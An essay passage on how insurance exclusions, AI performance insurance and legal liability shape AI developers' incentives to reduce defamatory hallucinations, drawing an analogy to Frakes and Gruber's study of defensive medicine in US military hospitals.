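Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data firm Verisk that exclude generative AI claims from general business policies, so a business may not be covered if an AI model it uses libels someone. One version excludes these claims only from the part of the policy that covers libel and slander. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

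A deployer whose insurance has such an exclusion may have to bear its losses itself, because developers' terms often cap what a customer can recover. So it has more reason to choose an accurate model, check the output, or avoid using AI for risky tasks. Verisk's clauses are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many businesses lack cover.

An insurance exclusion has much the same weakness as a blanket disclaimer. It applies equally to a model with a 4% hallucination rate and one with a 57% rate, so a deployer gets no better terms by switching to the one with the lower rate. Insurance would encourage accuracy more if premiums depended on a model's tested performance, as car insurance premiums depend on a driver's record.

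In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Before writing a policy, the insurer has to test the tool and decide what error rate to expect. A developer whose models were cheaper to insure could advertise that, even with a disclaimer in its terms. But the policy mainly covers a decline from the tested level, so a model that performed poorly in testing and didn't get worse would not trigger a payment.

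Insurance can also weaken incentives, because a fully insured developer doesn't pay for its own mistakes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims because insurers were reluctant to cover them fully. Those claims were mostly about copyright, but a developer that pays from its own funds has a stronger reason to prevent claims of any kind.

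### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

No study appears to have isolated the effect of disclaimers on how hard developers work on accuracy. Medicine provides a better-controlled test of a related question, which is how professionals behave when some of the people they might harm can't sue them.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule in the US military's health system that bars active-duty patients from suing over negligent care at military hospitals. Their family members can sue over care at the same hospitals, and everyone, including active-duty patients, can sue over care at civilian ones. Few other settings allow some patients to sue but not similar patients, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes.

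Soldiers tend to be younger and fitter than many of their relatives, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of military hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care. A closure gives active-duty patients the right to sue, which their families already had. If spending then rises more for soldiers than for their relatives, the difference suggests how liability affects spending.

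To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose average spending after a closure rises from $9,500 to $10,200 for active-duty patients and from $10,000 to $10,200 for family members. The move to civilian care accounts for the $200 increase that both groups share. The remaining $500 for active-duty patients, about 5% of their spending, can be attributed to the right to sue.

The actual estimate was also about 5%. Frakes and Gruber call it suggestive evidence that immunity reduces spending on hospital inpatients, and they found no measurable harm to patients' health. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said much of the difference appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

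So liability changed what doctors did, but only modestly, and the additional care had no visible benefit. Developers have responded to complaints about chatbots by blocking names and adding caveats, which, like diagnostic tests, are easy to point to in court. If developers reacted to liability as these doctors did, stronger legal exposure would lead to more such precautions and perhaps little improvement in accuracy.

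The analogy has serious limits, and several of them suggest that liability could matter more for developers:

- Doctors have professional duties, licences to protect and a patient in front of them. A developer has no comparable relationship with someone whom its model describes to a stranger.
- An extra test usually costs the doctor little because somebody else pays for it, whereas a developer bears the cost of its own accuracy work.
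- Families who sue over care at a military hospital generally sue the government, not the doctor. The study therefore measures a milder threat than a company faces when it is the defendant.
- Medical care may already have been good enough that a few more tests made no difference. Models that give wrong answers to most of the questions they can't answer correctly have much more room to improve.

A hospital can treat two patients differently according to whether they can sue, but a developer trains one model for everyone. It can't easily make that model more careful only about people with strong legal claims, so even modest liability could improve answers about people who would never go to court. But this depends on the developer responding by training the model, and after the complaints from Hood, Turley and Starbuck, the known response was to block a name.
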